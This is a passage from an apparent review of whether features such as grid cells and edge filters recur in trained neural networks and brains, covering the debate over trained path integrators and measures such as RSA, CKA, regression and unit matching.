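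### Why the target code leads to hexagons

The derivation by Sorscher and colleagues starts from a problem that all three networks share. Divide the arena into small bins. Let the matrix P contain the target for every place output in every bin, let G contain the activity of every hidden unit in every bin, and let W now stand for the output weights. Since the output layer can only form weighted sums, the hidden activity has to minimise

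‖P − GW‖²

The best G consists of mixtures of the leading eigenvectors of PPᵀ, a matrix of the similarities between the target codes in each pair of bins. These eigenvectors are again principal components. If the place bumps cover the arena evenly, the similarity of two bins depends only on the distance and direction between them, so the eigenvectors are waves, as with photographs.

The eigenvalue of each wave is the power that the place bump contains at that frequency. Consider a Gaussian bump of width 1, and two ways of giving it a negative surround by subtracting a second Gaussian of width 2. In one, both Gaussians have the same volume, and in the other they have the same height. Up to a constant factor, the power at each frequency is as follows:

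| Frequency (radians per unit of distance) | Gaussian | Difference, equal volumes | Difference, equal heights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 9.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 2.38 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.004 |
| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The plain Gaussian has the most power at frequency zero, which corresponds to a uniform value with no pattern. The difference of two Gaussians with equal volumes has no power at zero and peaks at an angular frequency of 0.96, or one wave every 6.5 units of distance. Hidden units trained to reproduce this target therefore do best with waves of about that length. If the two Gaussians instead have equal heights, they cancel at the centre and their difference is negative everywhere else, so the power peaks at frequency zero again.

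Waves of the best length work equally well in any direction across the floor, and so do their mixtures. PCA solutions are ambiguous in the same way when several eigenvalues are equal. In a small arena, the walls limit which directions are possible. When the best wavelength is nearly as long as the arena, only waves parallel to the walls fit, and together they form a square grid. This explains the square patterns under broad Gaussian targets. Shorter waves fit in many directions, and their mixtures look irregular.

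Nonnegative activity selects the hexagon. The table compares three patterns, each scaled so that its average square is 1:

| Pattern | Highest value | Lowest value | Average cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wave (stripes) | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 |
| Two waves at 90 degrees (square grid) | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Three waves at 60 degrees (hexagonal grid) | 2.45 | −1.22 | 0.82 |

The hexagonal pattern has tall peaks and shallow troughs, so it loses the least when negative values are forbidden. Sorscher and colleagues proved this more generally by writing a penalty on negative activity as a series of powers of the activity. The cube is the first power that differs between the candidate patterns. Each wave in a mixture can be represented as an arrow whose direction and length are the wave's direction and frequency. The cube of the mixture averages to zero unless three of these arrows sum to zero, and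 arrows of equal length can do so only if they form an equilateral triangle. The proof covers any nonlinear step that treats positive and negative activity differently enough to produce a cubic term, including a strict ban on negative values.

The theory explains modules less well. In simulations with many units, Sorscher and colleagues got hexagonal grids with several spacings, some in the ratio of 1.4 that biologists report. But they attributed this ratio to the wavelengths that fit in a square box, which differ by factors such as √2, and warned against treating it as an explanation of the brain's modules.

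### More than 11,000 networks

The derivation concerns the target code and does not involve velocity. In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) trained more than 11,000 networks to test how much path integration contributes to grid-like codes. They varied the architecture, the nonlinear step, the learning procedure, the random starting weights and, above all, the target code. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error stayed below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one hidden unit had a grid score above 0.8.

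Most of the networks learned to path integrate, but few had even one unit that passed the test for grid-like activity. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search around settings that had worked in earlier papers, so the exact proportion does not show how common grids are across all settings. Because that choice favoured grids, though, their rarity is stronger evidence that learning to path integrate is not enough to produce them.

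Networks trained to output coordinates, a distance and an angle, or plain Gaussian bumps developed no grids. Cueva and Wei had obtained square grids from coordinates, so other details of their training must have mattered. Only one target, a difference of softmaxes, produced grids at all often, and even then they depended on the width of the bumps and the random starting weights. A softmax here divides a Gaussian bump by the sum of all the bumps, so both parts of the difference have the same total, as in the equal-volume column above. The papers by Sorscher and colleagues described a difference of Gaussians with equal heights, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the version in the papers, they got no grids, as expected from its power at frequency zero.

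Most networks trained on differences of Gaussians had grid scores no higher than those of smoothed noise, even within the range where the theory allows lattices. In a dense search of 1,086 runs, one had higher grid scores than networks trained on the softmax target. Two other runs with the same settings but different random starts did not.

Two of the remaining results concern how well the grids match the brain's. Almost every network that formed grids formed a single module, and its spacing grew with the width of the target bumps. Researchers can therefore set the spacing by choosing the bump width, so the spacing doesn't predict anything about animals. Schaeffer and colleagues also made the target more like real place cells, which vary in size and often fire at several spots. They gave each output between one and several bumps, with widths drawn from 6 centimetres to 1 metre. The networks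 still path integrated accurately, but they no longer formed grids.

Nayebi and colleagues had earlier used networks that track movement to predict recordings from 620 entorhinal neurons in 12 mice. Their best network predicted the neurons almost as well as the neurons of other mice did, including the many that fit no named type. Schaeffer and colleagues suggested that such networks may predict well because their activity varies in many independent ways, which gives the weighted sum used to predict each neuron more patterns to combine. Among the architectures Schaeffer's group tested, those with higher-dimensional activity had higher prediction scores, but the group cautioned that this correlation was not yet strong evidence.

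### The reply and the rebuttal

In November 2022, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that the new simulations agreed entirely with their theory, since hexagonal grids had appeared where it predicts them and nowhere else. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that researchers had picked an improbable target because it yields grids, and had then presented the grids as a result of path integration. They said this had always been their complaint, rather than fine-tuning.

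The reply showed grids for target widths between 11 and 13 centimetres and called the result robust. Schaeffer and colleagues had varied the width from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that grids appeared at some widths but not others. They repeated this with networks of 4,096 hidden units, the size used in the reply, and got the same result.

The reply also came with new code that produced square lattices from plain Gaussian targets. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a different, more elaborate network, in which training silenced a random half of the grid-forming units at each step. With less silencing or a lower learning rate, the lattices disappeared but path integration remained as good. They also contradicted the theory more directly, reporting that networks with nonnegative activity and the favoured target contained square lattices as well as hexagonal ones, and that switching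 to nonnegative activity raised scores for square symmetry even more than scores for hexagonal symmetry.

The two groups agree more than their titles suggest, since both find that the shape of the target determines whether grids form. The 2019 paper had already shown hexagonal patterns in a one-layer network that receives no velocity input, so path integration is not what makes the patterns hexagonal in these models. The 2023 paper states in a short editorial summary that centre-surround outputs are essential, but its list of highlights attributes the grids to path integration and nonnegative activity alone, a claim that results from the 11,000 networks refute.

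Recorded place cells in the hippocampus lack the negative surround that the models' training target assumes, and a plain Gaussian describes them better. If place cells had this surround, the derivation would be a serious candidate for explaining real grid cells.

### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington (2026) approach the dispute from the other side in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a review of theories about what grid cells are good for. They set out four facts that a theory should explain:

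- Each grid cell fires on a hexagonal lattice.
- The lattices within a module are shifted copies of one another, with the same spacing and orientation.
- There are several modules with different lattices.
- Some neurons combine a grid with a preferred head direction, and so fire at the lattice points only when the animal faces a certain way.

The controversy over trained networks was mostly about the first fact. Dorrell and Whittington argue that the second is the real sign of path integration. A corridor with 12 positions, numbered 0 to 11, illustrates why. A code with one neuron per position needs 12 neurons, but a code with two modules needs only seven. One module has three neurons that take turns being active and repeat every three positions, and the other has four that repeat every four. At position 7, the active neurons are number 1 in the first module and number 3 in the second, the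 remainders when 7 is divided by 3 and by 4. If the animal moves forward two positions, the activity in each module shifts by two neurons, returning to 0 after the last one. The active neurons are then 0 and 1, the code for position 9.

The same rule works from every starting point because the neurons in a module have firing patterns that are shifted copies of one another. If the seven neurons fired at scattered positions instead, the effect of a step would depend on the whole combination of active neurons, and the brain would have to learn that effect separately for each place.

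Shifted copies of one grid are a poor code if the only goal is to store positions, because when one neuron in a module cannot distinguish two positions, none of the others can either. Theories that require only an efficient code therefore tend to predict other arrangements. Nonnegative PCA, for example, produces hexagonal units, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other, which nobody has observed within a real module. When researchers train a recurrent network on the same target and also require path integration, the axes align. In these models, then, the target produces the hexagons and path integration aligns them. The grid score cannot measure this alignment because it is calculated for each unit separately.

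Several modules also require a nonlinear step, as the corridor shows. Suppose a downstream neuron should respond only at position 7. The sum of the two neurons active there is 2 at position 7, but 1 at positions 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11. To respond at 7 alone, the downstream neuron needs a threshold, which is nonlinear. Such combinations therefore add little under objectives that reward only linear decoding. According to Dorrell and Whittington, these objectives keep rewarding greater separation between positions that are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and Whittington's alternative gives no further reward once two positions have sufficiently different codes, so the code improves where positions are still confused.

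They computed the best code under each combination of requirements, for nonnegative activity of limited total size and fewer neurons than positions:

| Decoding of position | Without path integration | With path integration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Place cells with one field | One module of grid cells |
| Nonlinear | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

When there were more neurons than positions, place cells were best in every case. Grid cells are therefore an efficient way to path integrate when neurons are scarce, but they are not the best code for space when path integration isn't required. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that path integration, nonlinear decoding and biological limits (low and nonnegative firing rates) together explain the first three facts.

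The evidence for the third is narrower than for the other two. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models in which several modules arise as the best solution without being built in, and both use the objective that Dorrell and Whittington proposed. One is a partly independent check because it comes from Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete's group. That network has no place-cell target. It receives the same set of steps in different orders, all leading to the same end point, and the objective rewards it for giving each position a consistent code that differs from the codes for other positions. Several modules formed in this network. The critics of the earlier models therefore also obtain grids from path integration, provided that the objective also rewards a good code for space.

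### The missing mechanism

No trained network has explained the fourth fact. In the standard hand-designed model, neurons that combine a grid with a head direction update the position code. Each receives input from a plain grid cell and passes activity to another grid cell, whose lattice is shifted slightly in the neuron's preferred direction. When the animal runs north, the north-preferring neurons are the most active, and the whole activity pattern moves north. Connections that physiologists have inferred from the timing of entorhinal neurons' firing match this shifted arrangement.

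Trained recurrent networks path integrate mainly with units that are active in parallel bands across the arena. Each set of these units tracks movement along one direction. Grid units form from the bands because the training target favours them, and some of these networks can path integrate without their grid units. Similarly, Nayebi and colleagues found that removing grid-like and border-like units from their models damaged performance about as much as removing units with no recognisable pattern. A network can therefore have units tuned like the brain's grid cells even though those units do little of the job that theorists assign to grid cells.

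### Objections from the reviewers

All three *eLife* peer reviewers of Dorrell and Whittington's article thought it overstated the experimental link between grid cells and path integration. In the most precise experiment, Gil and colleagues (2018) removed a type of receptor from brain regions around the hippocampus in mice. This disrupted the grid cells but left other spatially tuned neurons largely intact, and the mice became worse at path integration. One reviewer pointed out that path integration is hard to isolate in rodents and that these results allow other interpretations. The same reviewer noted that grids become irregular in large arenas and three-dimensional spaces, where animals still have to track their position. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to moderate their claims, but they still think the evidence as a whole points to path integration.

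Another objection is to the second fact, on which much of their argument depends, because real modules are less uniform than the theory assumes. Redman and colleagues (2025) found small but consistent differences in orientation and spacing among grid cells of one module, and other studies have found that a grid cell fires more strongly at some of its lattice points than at others. These irregularities could carry information about the local surroundings. Dorrell and Whittington reply that the recurrent network by Sorscher and colleagues shows a similar spread of orientations, so a path integrator can tolerate it, while turns of 30 degrees have not been found in animals. They concede that the uneven firing has no obvious role in their account.

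A third criticism of this whole line of modelling is that anyone who adjusts both the assumed function of grid cells and the biological constraints until grids appear learns little about either. If researchers already knew for certain what grid cells do, they could use a model to find which constraints produce the lattice. If they already knew the constraints, they could use a model to test a proposed function. Dorrell and Whittington reject this division because nearly every theory has parameters to fit, and they recommend reporting openly how far the result depends on them. Their answer is reasonable for comparing models, but a lattice that appears only after a search for settings that yield lattices is still weak evidence that a network and a brain reached the same solution independently.

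### Spatial tuning in image classifiers

Place and head-direction tuning can arise even in networks that have no spatial task. In *The Inevitability and Superfluousness of Cell Types in Spatial Cognition*, Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love examined networks built to recognise objects. They showed these networks views from many positions and headings in a virtual room, and found many units that resembled place cells, head-direction cells and border cells (neurons that fire near walls). Untrained networks with random weights had such units too. When Luo, Mok and Love excluded these units, they could still decode position from the rest.

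The finding extends the lesson of the number-tuned and face-selective units in untrained networks to spatial tuning, and it has a simple explanation. A camera's view changes gradually as it moves or turns, so a unit that responds to one view will also respond at neighbouring positions and headings. Many place cells keep firing at the right spot in the dark, when the animal has to rely largely on its own movements to track its position. An image classifier has no memory of its movements and receives the same black image everywhere in a dark room, so its units can't distinguish one position from another. Testing in the dark would therefore distinguish units that track position from units that recognise a view, whereas a rate map made in the light cannot.

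## How to test whether two systems share a feature

Rate maps, Gabor fits and predictions of brain responses measure different kinds of similarity. Researchers also use general measures that apply to any pair of systems. Each measure leaves out certain differences, so a high score means little unless one knows which ones.

All these measures start from the responses of both systems to the same *n* stimuli. The responses of network A form a table X, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. Y is the same kind of table for network B, or for the neurons or voxels of a brain. The formulas below assume that every column averages zero.

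### Four measures and one rotated network

Suppose network A has two units, x₁ and x₂, and the two units of network B are

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

y₂ = (x₂ − x₁)/√2

B's activity is A's activity with the axes turned by 45 degrees. Four stimuli produce these responses:

| Stimulus | x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
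| 4 | 0 | −1 | −0.71 | −0.71 |

Unit matching finds, for each of the *p* units in A, the unit in B whose responses correlate with it best, and averages these correlations:

(1/p) Σ_i max_j corr(x_i, y_j)

The correlation between x₁ and y₁ is 0.71, and no other pair has a higher correlation. This value depends on x₁ and x₂ being uncorrelated and having equal variance. If x₁ had four times the variance of x₂, its correlation with y₁ would be 0.89.

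Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced in 2008, turns the comparison of geometry into a score. It correlates the distances between stimuli *s* and *t* in one system with those in the other:

d_A(s, t) = ‖x(s) − x(t)‖

RSA score = corr(d_A, d_B) over all pairs

In network A, the distance is 2 between stimuli 1 and 2 and between stimuli 3 and 4, and 1.41 for the other four pairs. Network B has the same distances, so the score is 1. Many studies replace the distance with one minus the correlation between the two response patterns. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) point out in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* that RSA then becomes sensitive to rotation.

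Centred kernel alignment (CKA) also compares the similarities between stimuli, but it calculates them by multiplying activities. In its usual linear form it is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is the response of a unit in one network times the response of a unit in the other, summed over the stimuli. In the example, the four entries are 1.41 or −1.41, so the top of the fraction is 8. The bottom is 2.83 times 2.83, which is also 8, so CKA is 1.

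Linear regression predicts each unit of A from a weighted sum of B's units. The score is the share of A's variance that the best weights M explain:

R² = 1 − min_M ‖X − YM‖² / ‖X‖²

Here x₁ is exactly 0.71y₁ − 0.71y₂, and x₂ is exactly 0.71y₁ + 0.71y₂, so R² is 1.

Regression and the two measures of geometry agree in this case, but they separate if B also encodes one of its directions more strongly. The last column of this table gives the scores after multiplying y₂ by ten:

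| Measure | B rotated | B rotated, y₂ ten times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Best unit-to-unit correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| RSA with distances | 1 | 0.50 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |
| Regression, predicting A from B | 1 | 1 |

A perfect regression score means that a weighted sum of B's units can extract anything that a weighted sum of A's units can. Perfect RSA and CKA scores also mean that the geometry is the same, apart from an overall scale. The 0.71 means that no unit in B is tuned like any unit in A. For example, unit x₁ does not respond to stimulus 3, while y₁ responds to it as strongly as to stimulus 1. If x₁ were an edge detector, B would contain the same information about edges but have no edge-detecting unit.

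The choice of test matters for the claim that networks and brains share edge filters. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows the 64 first-layer filters of a version of AlexNet before and after a random rotation. Every rotated filter is a mixture of all 64 originals, yet regression, CKA and RSA with distances score the two sets as a perfect match. Only unit matching distinguishes edge filters from such mixtures.

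Unit matching also has a weakness, because a wide layer can match almost anything. For example, if two networks have three units each and no correlation between them, and a third network contains copies of all six units, the formula above gives the small networks a score of 0 with each other but 1 with the large one. Khosla and Williams's soft matching prevents this by giving both networks in a comparison the same total weight and requiring each unit's full share to be matched. Half of a small network's weight then has to go to unrelated units, so its score with the large network falls to 0.5.

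### Scores that arise by chance

Brain experiments typically have few stimuli and many units, so unrelated systems can score well. With 20 stimuli and 10,000 units unrelated to a given neuron, the best correlation between that neuron and any unit will typically be about 0.75. Researchers therefore choose the matching unit using some of the stimuli and calculate the correlation on the rest.

Regression has the same problem in a stronger form. If a layer has as many independent units as there are stimuli, regression can fit any set of responses exactly, because it has one adjustable weight for each response. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proved in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) that every measure unaffected by arbitrary invertible mixing of the units has this problem. They also trained ten copies of a convolutional network from different random weights and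 tested how often each measure matched a layer to the corresponding layer in another copy. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time and regression 45.4% of the time. In the transformers they tested, whose layers all had the same width, every measure did reasonably well.

Testing the regression on new stimuli removes most of this advantage, provided the new stimuli are independent of those used to fit it. For *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings of people reading passages of three or four sentences. Neighbouring sentences share a topic, and the fMRI signal changes slowly, so the researchers kept whole passages out of the fitting rather than single sentences.

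CKA passed Kornblith's check, but in its original form it too gives high scores to random data. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with *n* stimuli and *p* units each, the formula that Murphy and colleagues cite simplifies to approximately

p / (p + n + 1)

With 100 stimuli, the centered kernel alignment (CKA) score between two systems with unrelated random responses is 0.09 if each has 10 units, 0.91 if each has 1,000 and 0.99 if each has 10,000. The score rises because random patterns across many units are nearly at right angles to one another. In both systems, the response to each stimulus is then similar only to itself, and CKA counts this as agreement. Debiased CKA corrects for this by removing the contribution of each stimulus's similarity to itself.

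Murphy and colleagues showed how much correcting the bias in centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure, changes the results for real recordings. They compared two image networks with fMRI responses from the primary visual cortex and with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. As a control, they shuffled the brain data so that responses were paired with the wrong images. Uncorrected CKA was only slightly higher for the real fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and no higher for the real MEG data. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the real fMRI data, but it showed no similarity for the real MEG data. The uncorrected scores alone would have suggested that the networks matched both kinds of recording.

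Shuffling of this kind is called a permutation baseline. It keeps the statistics of each system and destroys only the link between stimulus and response, so a real match has to score higher than nearly all of the shuffled versions. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) uses such baselines to compare individual properties. It tests whether a change in the object, such as from inanimate to animate, has corresponding effects in the network and the brain, and divides the mismatch by the mismatch after shuffling. The match was closer for animacy (0.39) than for properties such as being made of metal (about 0.73), a difference that a single overall score would average out.

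To test whether training produced the match, which a permutation baseline can't show, researchers repeat the comparison with untrained or weight-shuffled networks, as Tuckute and colleagues did for sound. *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning* (Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla, 2025) compared copies of image networks that had started from different random weights, using the Procrustes score, which measures similarity after one representation is rotated to fit the other as well as possible. Training raised this score by about 145% on average in the earlier half of the layers and by 494% in the later half. The untrained copies scored above zero, especially in early layers, so part of the agreement there comes from the architecture and the images.

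Noise lowers scores, so a poor score can also mislead. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* reports an RSA correlation of 0.08 between a standard image classifier and the front part of the ventral temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. Such a number is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling, the score a perfect model would reach given the noise in the recordings. Suppose the stimulus accounts for 60% of the variance in a neuron's responses to single presentations, and random variation accounts for the other 40%. A model that explains 30% of the variance has explained half of what any model could. Averaging the responses to four repeats of each stimulus cuts the random variance to a quarter, which raises the ceiling from 60% to 86%.

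When comparing a system with a group of people, researchers often estimate the ceiling from how well one person's data agree with the average of the others. By this measure, *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* reports that one layer of AlexNet reached 62.1% of the ceiling's lower bound for human judgements of similarity between objects. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that two brains can align closely even if they share only some features, so reaching the ceiling wouldn't prove that a model computes what a brain does.

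### Predicting the visual cortex

Regression became the standard test for vision after a 2014 study by Daniel Yamins and colleagues. They recorded from V4 and from the inferior temporal cortex, a later area important for recognising objects, while macaques viewed thousands of images of objects on unrelated backgrounds. They used regression to predict each recording site's responses from a network's units. Of the many networks they tried, those that categorised objects better also tended to predict the inferior temporal cortex better, although the networks themselves had not been trained on brain data. In the best network, the last layer explained about half of the explainable variance in the inferior temporal cortex, and an intermediate layer matched V4 best.

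The study suggested that researchers could infer what shaped the brain by varying a network's architecture, task or training images and seeing which change improves the predictions. This works only if different networks get different scores. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues tested how well 224 networks predicted fMRI responses from people looking at photographs of natural scenes, using sets of networks that differed in one factor at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted high-level visual cortex about equally well, as did networks trained on images alone and networks trained on images with captions. The choice of training images made the largest consistent difference. Many networks that predicted the brain well had clearly different representations, and the researchers concluded that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible.

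Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* and take the same view. They add that models that perform better on tasks don't always predict the brain better, and that models rarely reach the noise ceiling. Measures of geometry are less flexible than regression, but they don't separate the networks well either. Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI. Some networks fully matched lower visual areas for pictures of real objects, but none fully matched higher areas. For artificial objects, the networks fell short in both lower and higher areas, and the pattern was similar whatever their architecture or training.

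Two different systems can get a high similarity score because they share a single dominant feature. Suppose two networks share one feature with a variance of 100, and each also has a feature with a variance of 1 that the other lacks. Their linear CKA is 0.9999, although half of each network's features are missing from the other. *Representation biases* argues that this is a practical concern because trained networks tend to represent simple features much more strongly than complex ones, even when both matter equally for the task.

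The result of a regression also depends on which system is used to predict the other. If a network contains every feature of a brain area and a thousand others, it will predict the neurons perfectly, and the extra features won't lower its score. In 2025, Sabine Muzellec and Kohitij Kar reversed the procedure and predicted network units from neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. The neurons predicted the units less well than the units predicted the neurons, so these networks contain a good deal that the recorded neurons do not. The recordings covered far fewer neurons than a brain area has, which makes it harder to tell how much of the gap reflects a real difference between the networks and the brain area.

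### Whether individual axes match

Unit matching is a stricter test than regression. To check whether it detects anything beyond shared geometry, the experimenter rotates one system's activity at random, which keeps all distances the same, and repeats the matching. If the score falls, the original units were closer to the other system's units than arbitrary directions are.

Many layers replace negative values with zero in each unit separately, so rotating the activity before that step changes what the layer computes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls the units of such a layer a privileged basis, meaning that the layer's design encourages features to line up with individual units, though they often don't.

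Kapoor and colleagues ran the rotation test on pairs of image networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In VGG19, a convolutional network, the matching score ranged from 0.29 to 0.80 across layers with the original units and from 0.17 to 0.56 after rotation. Three other architectures also scored lower after rotation. Networks that differ only in their starting weights therefore tend to develop similar individual units as well as similar geometry.

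Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues report in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2025) that the same holds between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input, such as images or sounds. They also found that axis alignment separates some models that standard measures rate about equally, so it might break the ties that Conwell and colleagues found.

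Language models give a less clear result. De Varda and colleagues compared 12 of them with fMRI recordings of nine people reading sentences, and matched each of 273 voxels with its best single unit. Random rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one set of sentences and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. Every model showed the drop in both sets, but the correlations were small even before rotation. When the models were compared with one another, random rotation lowered the average only from 0.27 to 0.25, while an optimised rotation raised it well above the original value. They call the axes "partially canonical", and say that the original axes in vision and hearing come much closer to the best possible rotation.

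As with the sound networks, showing that a feature matches a voxel does not show that it matches a neuron. A voxel has distinctive tuning only where similarly tuned neurons lie close together.

### Prediction and mechanism

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argued more broadly in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2023) that good predictions on large collections of photographs don't show that a network and the brain work in the same way, because many properties of photographs vary together. A network might predict the brain's responses to animals from the texture of their fur when the brain is responding to their shape.

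RSA can mislead because its score depends on the test images as well as the systems. For example, one system might encode only shape and another only texture, with two possible values for each. If every animal shape in the test images has fur and every tool shape has a metal surface, the two systems produce identical distances and an RSA score of 1. Adding a metal animal shape and a furry tool shape, so that all four combinations occur once, lowers the score to −0.5, because images that differ only in texture are far apart in one system and identical in the other.

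Bowers and colleagues therefore recommended experiments that vary one property at a time, as psychologists do, and listed many in which networks behave differently from people. The journal published their article with commentaries. James DiCarlo, Yamins and others replied that the critics offered no alternative model that takes images as input and predicts as much, and recommended adding the psychological findings to public benchmarks. Tal Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't refute the whole approach. Felix Wichmann, Simon Kornblith and Robert Geirhos thought that the limitations of current networks often disappear in later ones, and that a model should both predict and explain. Drew Linsley and Thomas Serre, by contrast, reported that as networks became larger and more accurate, their strategies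 became less like those of people.

In their response, Bowers and colleagues agreed that neural networks will have an important role in modelling vision, but maintained that researchers often claim more similarity to the brain than their evidence supports. They are right that a good prediction score doesn't prove that a network shares the brain's mechanisms, and the results of Conwell and colleagues support this. But the replies are also right that this doesn't rule out a network that does share them.

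Controlled comparisons give mixed results. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) restated known effects in human and animal vision as comparisons of distances to test them in networks. In the Thatcher effect, for example, upside-down eyes and mouth look grotesque in an upright face but are hard to notice when the whole face is inverted. Networks trained to recognise objects showed this effect but not others, such as those that depend on three-dimensional shape or on objects partly hiding one another. Some effects appeared even in networks with random weights, so sharing those effects with people is no evidence of similar learning.

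### Model metamers

An experimenter who varies one property at a time has to guess which property matters. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using the network to generate the test stimuli. Metamers are physically different stimuli that produce the same response in a system. For example, a layer whose only unit computes x₁ + x₂ responds identically to (3, 1) and (2, 2), so no later layer can distinguish them.

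To make a model metamer, Feather and colleagues recorded a layer's activity for a natural image or sound. They then adjusted random noise by gradient descent until it produced nearly the same activity in that layer. They accepted the metamer only if its activity matched the original's far better than the activity of random pairs of natural stimuli matched, and if the network put the metamer and the original in the same category.

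People then tried to recognise the metamers, choosing among 16 categories for images and 793 words for speech. They could recognise most metamers from early layers, but recognition fell in later layers. For the last layers of ten image networks it was close to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. Recognition fell in the same way for two speech networks. Four of the image networks had ranked in the top 11 on a benchmark of how well networks predict neural recordings, so a network can predict these recordings well and still produce metamers that people can't recognise.

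A network can pass this test even if people can tell a metamer from the original, as long as they recognise the same object or word in both. A network that fails therefore discards differences that matter for human recognition. Passing would be weaker evidence, because people might still ignore differences that the network preserves.

Networks trained without labels also failed, so labels are not the cause. Changes to the training or architecture made some metamers easier to recognise, but never as easy as natural stimuli. Feather and colleagues also tested one network's metamers on other networks. The other networks usually could not recognise the metamers that people could not recognise, so much of the mismatch is specific to each network. Many networks could therefore share some features with one another and with people, while also having features of their own.

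### Images that drive chosen neurons

Synthesised images can also directly test how well a network models a neuron. Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo did this in macaque V4 in 2019. They fitted a network's units to the responses of V4 recording sites, then used the fitted model to synthesise images that should drive a chosen site as strongly as possible. When the monkeys saw these images, the sites responded on average about 40% more strongly than to the most effective natural images. They also tried to activate one site while keeping its neighbours quiet, but this worked less completely.

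Showing a neuron images synthesised from a model is a harder test of the model than predicting responses to more photographs. The images look unlike anything in the fitting data, and they separate many of the naturally co-occurring properties that Bowers and colleagues worried about. If the model had learned only a correlate of the neuron's preferred feature, its images would probably fail to drive the neuron. Ding and colleagues applied the same logic in mice, showing synthesised images to the neurons from which the images had been derived.

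The method works only if the network makes the prediction. Carlos Ponce and colleagues, also in 2019, used a network only to generate pictures, and chose which ones to keep and vary based on how neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex fired. The resulting images excited the neurons strongly, and some had parts resembling faces. These images show a neuron's preferences with few assumptions, but they are not evidence that the network has a unit or direction with the same tuning.

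A successful prediction does not rule out other networks that would have predicted the same response. To tell such networks apart, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) synthesised images on which the networks disagree as much as possible, and asked people what they saw. On handwritten digits and small photographs, networks that also model how images are distributed predicted people's answers better than networks that only learn to assign labels, though none predicted them fully.

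## How widely features recur across tasks, data and architectures

Two networks can share a feature because they are alike in nearly every other way. How strongly a shared feature supports universality therefore depends on how the networks differ. They may have different random starting weights, training tasks, training data, architectures or even kinds of input. Simon and colleagues cite behaviour that recurs across systems as one reason to expect a theory of deep learning, because it clarifies which phenomena need an explanation.

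### Different random starting weights

The smallest change is to retrain the same network from new random weights. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li and colleagues did this with four copies of an image classifier similar to AlexNet, all trained on ImageNet. They correlated the units of one copy with those of another and paired them in two ways. One method gave every unit a different partner, and the other gave every unit its best match, even if several units shared that match. If each feature had a unit to itself in every copy, both methods would produce the same pairs.

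Some units had a close match in the other copies, but others had none. Li and colleagues also found groups of units that together encoded the same features as a group in another copy, but divided those features differently among their units. A search for matching single units therefore misses part of what the copies share. Kapoor and colleagues' rotation test is consistent with these findings, since the units of retrained image networks matched better than arbitrary directions did, but far from perfectly.

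Language models share fewer single units. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five versions of the language model GPT-2 that differed only in their random start. They ran the versions on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and, for each unit, found the most strongly correlated unit in each of the other four. They called a unit universal if these correlations averaged more than 0.5 higher than correlations with randomly rotated activity.

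Only 1 to 5% of the units met the threshold, depending on the model. These units usually had a recognisable role, such as responding to words that begin with a particular letter. A different threshold would change the share, which counts only features that have their own unit.

### Different tasks and training images

In *How Transferable Are Features in Deep Neural Networks?* (2014), Jason Yosinski and colleagues tested whether features learned for one task are useful for another. They divided ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first few layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the categories in B. As a control, they did the same with layers copied from network B.

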